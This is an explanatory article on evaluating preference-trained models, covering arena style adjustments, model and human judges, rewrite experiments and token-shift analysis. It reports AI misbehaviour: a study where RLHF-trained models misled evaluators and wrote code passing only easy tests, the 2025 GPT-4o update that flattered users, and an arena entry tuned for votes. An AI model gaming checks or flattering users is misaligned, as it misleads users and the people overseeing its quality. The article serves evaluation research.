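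If both checkpoints were instead compared against a common set of other models, the evaluator can fit a rating for each checkpoint with and without style terms. The remaining share is the difference between the style-adjusted ratings divided by the difference between the raw ratings. It can exceed 100% if the later checkpoint writes more plainly than the earlier one.

### Style terms in public arenas

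Public arenas show users answers from two anonymous models and ask which is better. They turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, and several now add terms for presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the first version for Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad z_f \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

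$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' ratings. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the amounts in the two answers, $z_f$ is their standardized relative difference, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's weight. Because the difference is divided by the sum $f_A + f_B$, 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

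The weights depend on which features are in the regression together:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four included in the regression, an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning ($e^{0.249} = 1.28$). The weight on lists fell by nearly three quarters once length was included, because longer answers usually contain more lists. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

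The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach. Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of its Bradley-Terry model, and the company, then called LMArena, published the code as a Python package that evaluators can run on their own comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections unrelated to style for votes collected during ordinary conversations. One adjusts for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to.

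Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another arena, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Slower answers also tended to win. Users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also write better answers.

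### What the French votes show

In *What Wins a Vote?*, the most detailed analysis of style in arena votes, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They reconstructed the text each user could see when voting and measured its formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

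Bold text and vocabulary variety stood out in the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. Each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and each additional standard deviation of vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these odds correspond to win rates of 52.6% and 53.9%. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on answer length.

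Small advantages like these can add up. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. If all three associations were causal, a model one standard deviation ahead on each would win about 58% of otherwise even contests, though its answers might contain nothing more useful than before.

Length, bold text and lists tend to occur together, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. When Zilinskas and colleagues included bold text as the only style feature, its association was 27.0%. It fell to 19.0% when they added the other formatting features, and to 11.0% when they also added length and language. For lists, the figures were 16.8%, 6.6% and 1.7%, the last too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator can still use the combined adjustment to estimate how much presentation matters overall, but these figures don't show that lists have no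 effect.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The ratings before and after adjustment still had a correlation of 0.93, so the overall order changed much less than the positions of individual models.

There is no sign that adjustment brought the ranking closer to measured capability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. These differences are within the margin of error, and the index did not cover some of the models that moved most on the live leaderboard.

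One possible reason is that better models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headings correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. Voters may like the formatting itself, or stronger models may organize their answers better. The votes are consistent with either explanation, and probably with a mix of both.

The association with bold text was also much weaker in longer conversations. It was 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several, while the association with vocabulary variety dropped only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But formatting could plausibly matter less once a user has seen how a model handles follow-up questions. If so, a gain measured on single questions may overstate how much presentation matters in longer conversations.

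### How regression can remove too much or too little

An answer is often longer because it says more, as the boiling-point answer does by including the Fahrenheit figure, so setting the difference in length to zero also removes part of the credit for the extra content. LMSYS gives the example of written-out reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

The French votes offer some support for this. Among answers shorter than the median, each extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This difference is easier to explain if short answers often leave out something the user needs than if voters simply like long text.

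Vocabulary variety raises the same problem. An answer can use more varied words because it is better written or because it names more specific things. Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalized words as a rough way of removing names, and the association remained, at 13.3%. Technical terms could still account for part of it, so controlling for variety may remove some of the gain that comes from substance.

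Regression removes too little of the effect of style when it omits a feature that influences judges. Tone is an obvious candidate because preference training often makes models friendlier. Without a term for tone, the benefit of a warmer answer counts towards the model's rating as if it were substance. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model sort answers into five tones and added tone and emoji to its style terms. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

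If preference training adds about the same amount of bold text to every answer, a regression on only the before and after checkpoints can't separate an advantage due to bold text from an advantage due to anything else. AlpacaEval has a similar weakness because it estimates the weight of length separately for each model, from the variation among that model's own answers. If those answers are all longer than the baseline's by a similar amount, there is little variation from which to estimate the weight, and the penalty on $\phi$ makes the regression attribute more of the advantage to the model itself.

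Using votes on many models helps because some models write more plainly than others, but the evaluator must then assume that bold text affects votes equally in every model's answers. Reusing weights from another arena is also risky, and weights from human votes may not suit a model judge. LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting, while in the French data bold text had a slightly stronger association with votes than length did. The weights from these two analyses aren't directly comparable because the features are scaled differently, and the users, languages and models also differed.

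### Do judges put style above substance?

If presentation accounts for most judged gains, models that win more comparisons needn't be better in other ways. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* with SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Its 152,380 test items have known right answers. The paper compares models' scores on SOS-Bench with their win rates on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a model judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with GPT-4's.

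In three cases, Feuer and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model after SFT and again after DPO. The table gives the change in points, with each row named after the SFT data:

| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judged win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge preferred all three models after DPO, although each had lost some knowledge. The changes in instruction following were well within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude from results like these that judges' preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following. The table supports that conclusion less strongly for safety, since all three safety scores rose and the largest increase came with the largest judged gain. Three pairs of models are too few to establish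 a relationship in either direction.

The paper also compares how benchmarks rank eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto correlated 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, while LiveBench and HELM correlated 0.94 with each other. But with only eight models, a 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

To see what the judges responded to, Feuer and colleagues asked them to score five qualities as well as give an overall score. Across four judges, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations may overstate how much style decides the verdict, because the same judge gave all the scores. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may give it a high style score for that reason.

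Deliberately altered answers give more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues changed answers from their highest-scoring model in one way at a time. They introduced the factual errors themselves, changing one important fact in each answer. For the other changes, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers while keeping every factual claim.

| Change to the answers | Loss of judged score |
|---|---:|
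| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Making the model's answers sarcastic lowered its score over seven times as much as putting a factual error in every answer. That is a concern for anyone using these win rates to choose a model for medical or legal questions. But the judge may have missed the errors, so the result doesn't quite show that it weights tone more heavily than accuracy. For this test, Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge than the benchmark's standard one. The score is the same whether a judge misses an error or detects it but doesn't penalize it, and a stronger judge or a reference answer would fix only the first problem.

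The penalties for sarcasm and compression also reflect more than style. Most people asking for help would have good reason to reject an obnoxious reply. Compressing an answer as far as possible can remove examples, explanations and warnings even if every factual claim survives, so some of the 63% loss may reflect a real drop in usefulness.

The mismatch between judged win rates and SOS-Bench could likewise arise because the judgments capture real qualities that the benchmarks leave out, such as whether an explanation suits a beginner or a plan covers the steps that matter. Tests with fixed answers barely measure these qualities. Feuer and colleagues treat instruction following as their measure of helpfulness, but a model can obey every stated constraint and still explain things badly. The SOS-Bench results show that a higher win rate doesn't guarantee more knowledge or better compliance.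 To show that the rest of the gain is only style, an evaluator would have to change the style and nothing else.

### Rewrite the answers and judge them again

LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both say that settling the matter would require an experiment that randomly varies presentation. For a before-and-after comparison, the simplest version is to rewrite both checkpoints' answers in the same plain style and judge them again. In the invented example, the later checkpoint won 65% of the original comparisons. If it wins 58% after rewriting, its log-odds have fallen from 0.62 to 0.32, so about half the gain remains.

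*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used this approach to study self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a shared style, either attractive or humorous. Two self-preference scores fell to 1.4% and 7.2% with the attractive style, and to 1.2% and 5.9% with the humorous one. Style therefore explained some of the preference. The rest may come from content, or from traces of the original style that survived the rewriting.

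The rewriter's unintended changes, such as corrected typos, can be large enough to matter. Reber and colleagues found that after two rewrites, which should have returned each answer's sentiment to where it began, a reward model's scores had still shifted. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, their double-rewrite estimate is

$$\text{effect} = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

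where $R$ is the score, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten without the feature, and the outer rewrite puts the feature back.

Suppose, in another invented example, that formatting adds 0.7 to an answer's score and the rewriter's corrections add 0.5. The original formatted answer scores 6.0. A rewrite without formatting scores $6.0 - 0.7 + 0.5 = 5.8$, so comparing that rewrite with the original makes formatting seem worth only 0.2. A second rewrite that restores the formatting scores 6.5, and the two rewrites differ by the correct 0.7.

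The method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and simply add to the score. Formatting can break the first condition, because turning a table into prose may drop a few figures that turning it back won't restore. The evaluator should compare the claims in a sample of answers before and after rewriting, and check separately for lost figures, caveats and steps.

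Rewriting also gives a better way to study length in reward models. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores on average, it may favour length itself, or the long answers in the sample may be better. Reber and colleagues point out that comparing averages can show a large effect even when the reward model doesn't respond to the feature. If the reward model does favour length, a model trained against it can raise its score just by writing more. Developers can also address such biases during training, for instance by balancing length within the preference pairs.

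Length is hard to change on its own, however. Making an answer much longer requires adding material, and if that material is padding, the answer gets worse. A test with padded answers measures the effect of padding, which may be quite different from the effect of the longer answers that a trained model writes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tests preference models for several biases, tests for vagueness by asking for two versions of about the same length, one giving a broad overview and the other going into more depth on a single point. This separates vagueness from length, but the two versions also differ in content, so the comparison isn't purely one of style.

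An evaluator could make two comparisons with the released SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3. The first would compare both checkpoints' answers after rewriting them in the same plain style, to measure the DPO checkpoint's remaining advantage. The second would compare two rewrites of the SFT checkpoint's answers, one plain and one in the DPO checkpoint's usual style, to measure the effect of that style alone. If the two effects add up to roughly the original gain in log-odds, it makes sense to divide the gain between content and style. If their sum is well below the original gain, the DPO checkpoint's formatting may work best with its own content, as when numbered steps make a good set of instructions easier to follow.

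## Compare model judges with human judges and with task results

If a gain remains after the answers are rewritten, it doesn't come from presentation. But it still reflects only a judge's opinion of the content, and on AlpacaEval the judge is a language model. To find out whether the later checkpoint helps people more, an evaluator needs some people to compare the answers and others to use the model for a job whose result the evaluator can score.

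### Three measurements of the same two checkpoints

The SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct can be compared in three ways. A model judge can read both checkpoints' answers to a prompt and pick one. A person can do the same without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. To compare task results, an evaluator can give people a job, randomly assign each of them one checkpoint as an assistant, and score the finished work by a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answers. For example, code can be scored by whether it passes a set of hidden tests.

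Suppose the model judge favours the later checkpoint, as it did for Olmo. What that means depends on the other two measurements:

| People's choice | Task result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Better | The later model is more helpful, though style may explain part of the preference |
| Later checkpoint | No different | People like the answers more but gain nothing measurable from them, or the task was too easy or too short to show a gain |
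| Later checkpoint | Worse | The answers have become more pleasant or more convincing without becoming more useful |
| No preference | Better | The benefit is real but hard to see when reading an answer |
| No preference | No different | The gain reflects the model judge's own preferences |

"No different" has to pass the same equivalence test as a flat benchmark score.

Task results are the most informative of the three measurements, but they take by far the most effort to collect. If 60% of users succeed with the earlier checkpoint and 65% with the later one, an evaluator needs about 1,470 users per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same probability takes about 785 comparisons, and one person can make dozens in an afternoon. Having each user do several tasks, switching between the checkpoints at random, reduces the number of users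 needed, but most evaluators still use only a model judge.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

People usually defend model judges by pointing out that they often agree with human judges. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared its judge, GPT-5-nano, with three annotators on 60 questions from each of two Reddit forums. The judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time, so by this measure the judge was about as good as another person.

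An agreement rate doesn't show which way the disagreements go. For example, people might prefer the later checkpoint's answer in 60% of pairs, and the judge might agree with them on 75% of pairs. If the judge is equally likely to disagree whichever answer people prefer, its win rate for the later checkpoint is $0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.55$, which understates the gain. If it disagrees only on pairs where people preferred the earlier answer, its win rate is 85%. If it disagrees only where they preferred the later one, its win rate is 35%, and the gain looks like a loss.

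The evaluator should therefore count the pairs where only the judge chose the later checkpoint and subtract the number where only the person did. Dividing the result by the total number of pairs gives the judge's win rate minus the human win rate.

### Where model judges and people differ

Model and human judges disagree in a consistent direction about citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions, and had four open models judge the same pairs. Their regression also accounts for length, unique content and the models that wrote the answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. A dash marks an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

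| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |

All four model judges rewarded a wide range of sources about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did. Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the sources, so they were rewarding the appearance of broad sourcing. Gemma and Qwen also strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed a slight preference for shorter ones that could be due to chance. If preference training teaches a model to write longer answers that cite more widely, Gemma's verdict will probably overstate how much researchers like the change.

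In creative writing, model judges agree with human judges only slightly more often than chance. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, assembled 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, speeches and other pieces in English and Chinese. They excluded pieces with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. They kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on which piece was better. Fourteen model judges picked the piece the annotators preferred 53.9% of the time on average, and four ordinary reward models, which output only a score, did so 52.7% of the time.

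The paper's abstract contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that reason in writing before they score, but that figure is one model's score on the English pairs. The other two such models scored 56.8% and 62.5%, so written reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

Some of the judges were not guessing, even though the average was near 50%. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs (95% interval about 38% to 46%), so it tended to favour the writing that the annotators liked less. Length could be part of the reason, because the pairs were only loosely matched for length. Among the English pieces, the lengths of the preferred ones varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Either way, a higher win rate from a model judge on creative prompts is weak evidence of whether readers would prefer the later checkpoint's writing.

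### Why model judges disagree with one another

Changing the judge can change the size of the gain and sometimes turn it into a loss. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. The study had 21 model judges pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate prompts, the judges decided which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as detail, clarity and correctness.

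When judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, the 19 judges in the main analysis split 8 to 11 over which was better, even though all 19 rated the second answer more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

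Much of the disagreement between judges, then, is about how much weight each quality should get. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights by fitting a regression to each judge's choices. Each judge's weights hardly changed when they refitted the regression on different halves of the data, but the weights differed a good deal between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

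Datasets also differ in which answers their labels favor. The more verbose answer tends to win in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A model that learned to pad its answers could therefore score higher on Nectar and lower on PPE Best-of-K with no change in its knowledge.

The high average agreement also obscures disagreements about correctness. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. If the question has a right answer and the judges disagree about which response is more correct, at least one judge is wrong.

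A model judge's priorities, at least, can be corrected with fairly few labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of the individual qualities and used regression to learn new weights for them from a dataset's own labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and in a test on three datasets most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. An evaluator could collect a few hundred human choices between the two Olmo checkpoints and fit a model judge to them in the same way. The adjusted judge would come closer to people's priorities, but it would still make the same mistakes about accuracy.

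### When people approve of wrong answers

Human judges also make mistakes, especially when they don't have enough time to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes those mistakes more common. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older form of preference training that produced InstructGPT.

In the reading task, a 7B Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a 7B DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to decide whether the models' answers were right. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts,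 and neither knew whether a model had answered before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

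Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct answers barely moved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model could answer doesn't distort it.

In the first reading experiment, people's verdicts were less accurate than chance after the model was trained, and not much better before. This is unsurprising because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. Human verdicts made under these conditions are not a reliable standard for checking a model judge.

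The programming experiment shows how people can come to approve of incorrect programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it usually failed as soon as people tried them. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which pushed people towards relying on tests.

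Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the published code and found that it left the reading model little to learn except persuasion. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

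Chandna and colleagues then reran the arena-vote version. They gave both the trained model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the story again and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

One of the original authors told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had also not seen the full text of the story. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

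The original finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models still holds, but it is much less clear that ordinary preference training produces such models. A higher approval rate is poor evidence of helpfulness if the people or models supplying the reward couldn't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. If they could, approval and correctness can rise together, and accuracy did rise in the corrected run.

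### Programmers' ratings and programmers' speed

Approval can also be a poor measure of usefulness when nobody is misled. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without a model. Each of the others had one of seven models, which either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4o, are several generations old, but few studies have compared programmers' preferences with their results for so many models.

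Without a model, people took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 reduced that time by 78 seconds, CodeLlama 34B by 64 and GPT-4o by 60, although only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. People using CodeLlama 7B took 10 seconds longer than those without a model. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

The programmers' preferences followed a different order. They worked faster with CodeLlama 34B than with CodeLlama 7B, but they accepted 5% of the 34B model's code completions, compared with 9% of the 7B model's, and rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2). Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of CodeLlama 7B or GPT-3.5.

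Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track productivity. The evidence from the two CodeLlama models is weak, because most groups had only 25 to 35 people and the gap between 5% and 9% could easily be chance. Their comparison of chat with autocomplete is more convincing, because programmers rated the chat models as significantly more helpful but did about equally well with either.

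Benchmark scores were also an imperfect guide to how much a model helped users. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, but people who used it through chat were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. A large benchmark gain may therefore do little for users. Similarly, a change to a model may help users without raising its benchmark scores.

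These comparisons don't isolate preference training, since the models also differ in size and developer. The design would suit the Olmo checkpoints, though. An evaluator could randomly assign programmers to the SFT or the DPO checkpoint, with the same interface and response time, and measure the programmers' speed, success and preferences.

### Experts grading real work

When a trial with users costs too much, experts can grade the model's work as they would grade a colleague's. The research group Epoch AI does this with tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, which most benchmarks don't. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

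In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the models come from different companies and may differ at every stage of training. But a model can evidently lead a benchmark index and still fall short on real work, so benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a later checkpoint does a job better.

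Model judges tend to favour their own answers, so an evaluator who wants expert grading should be wary of using a model instead, particularly one related to the model under test. To grade the Olmo checkpoints, experts would need a written standard and answers in random order, with nothing to show which checkpoint produced each answer.

### Two releases in 2025

Favourable reactions from users have misled a developer about a release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

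According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers noticed before the release that something seemed slightly off. OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Users responded well in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups, and those results persuaded the company to go ahead.

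The article attributes the behaviour to training too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of other reward models. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect, and that OpenAI had no targeted test for excessive friendliness.

So people did prefer the later version, at least in the short term, but the tests that decided the launch didn't measure how its advice affected them. Someone can press thumbs-up seconds after a model praises a rash decision, long before the decision turns out badly. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much any single part of training contributed. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from training on the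 judgments of paid annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also notes that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". An average win rate has the same limitation, because a checkpoint can win 60% of comparisons overall and still serve some groups of users worse than the previous checkpoint did.

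In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama 4*, by the software developer Willison, quotes Meta's announcement, which gave an arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and many users wrongly assumed that it was the publicly released model. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that when the unmodified Maverick entered the arena, it ranked below rivals that were already months old.

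LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the arena entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customized model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

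This is fairly close to the comparison an evaluator would want, because the two versions belong to the same model family and got very different results from human voters. LMArena's later adjustment for tone also lowered the experimental version's rank, which suggests that its manner explains part of its success. But votes alone can't show whether it was more or less useful than the public version. Testing that would require the missing third measurement, in which people do the same tasks with each version.

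### Do the gains hold on unfamiliar prompts?

The measured gain in human preference or task results also depends on which prompts the evaluator used. If those prompts resemble the preference data, the measured gain may be larger than the gain people with other needs will get.

Karouzos and colleagues trained models to summarize informal Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. During SFT, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit summaries alone and Olmo 3 7B on both Reddit and news summaries. For both models, DPO used only preferences about Reddit summaries. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

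| Model and stage | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 41.5% | 40.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% |

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, about half of DPO's improvement carried over to news articles, which the preference data did not contain. In log-odds, Llama gained 1.80 on Reddit posts and 0.90 on news articles, and Olmo gained 2.32 and 1.09. They emphasize that DPO over-specializes, because Llama's gap between the two kinds of text widened from 23.5 to 31.8 points, but its win rate on news articles also rose by 22 points. This Olmo model was trained from the base model on summarization only, so the share that carries over could be quite different for the released checkpoints, whose preference data covers many more tasks.

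The judge can also fail to penalize answers that don't suit the new subject. In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested it on cooking questions. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and oven fires. With an ordinary judge prompt, DPO had a win rate of 61.5% on the cooking questions and SFT had 60.1%. When the researchers told the judge to penalize answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the figures fell to 57.6% and 57.1%. DPO's advantage over SFT was too small to matter much with either prompt.

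A pairwise judge sees only one pair of answers at a time, so it also can't notice when a model's answers have all begun to sound the same. Karouzos and colleagues also trained Llama to prefer a larger model's summaries of news articles to the original ones. Its win rate on news reached 78.5%, but about 10% of its summaries now followed a single template, compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. The template opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argued or advised.

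An evaluator of the Olmo checkpoints can guard against both problems by including types of prompts that are rare in the 260,000 preference pairs and by reading a few dozen answers from the same checkpoint in a row.

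## Compare next-token probabilities before and after training

Judges and users respond to finished answers, but an evaluator with both checkpoints can also go through an answer one token at a time and find where training changed what the model would write next. These measurements are sound, but a model can change in important ways while nearly all of its next-token choices stay the same. The comparisons therefore don't establish that post-training mostly changes style, although researchers have often cited them as evidence for this.

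### How base rank works

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Give the trained model a prompt and let it write an answer, always taking its most probable next token.
2. At each position, give the earlier model the same prompt and everything the trained model wrote before that position.
3. Rank all the tokens the earlier model could write next by their probability. The place of the trained model's token in this ranking is its base rank.
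4. Count the position as unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

Suppose the trained model answers the boiling-point question with "Water boils at 100 °C (212 °F) at sea level." For the opening token, the earlier model ranks "100" first and "Water" fifth, so the first position is shifted. After "Water", the tokens "boils" and "at" are easy to predict, and the earlier model ranks each of them first, as it probably does the "100" that follows.

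Lin and colleagues compared the Llama 2 7B base model with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted tokens were often words that organize an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry". Facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the two models had the same first choice for the breed's name, weight and length.

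The two models also differed most at the start of an answer. The average base rank fell below 5 after about five tokens and stayed there. Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. As a separate kind of evidence, they tested whether a good prompt could get a base model to answer like a trained one.

These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training. The paper includes two other pairs of models, Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, where the trained model had only SFT. In both pairs, the share of shifted positions was about as low as for Llama 2 Chat, which also had preference training. SFT alone could therefore account for most of the shifts, or preference training could have changed different tokens without raising the total.

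### Few shifted tokens don't mean that only style changed

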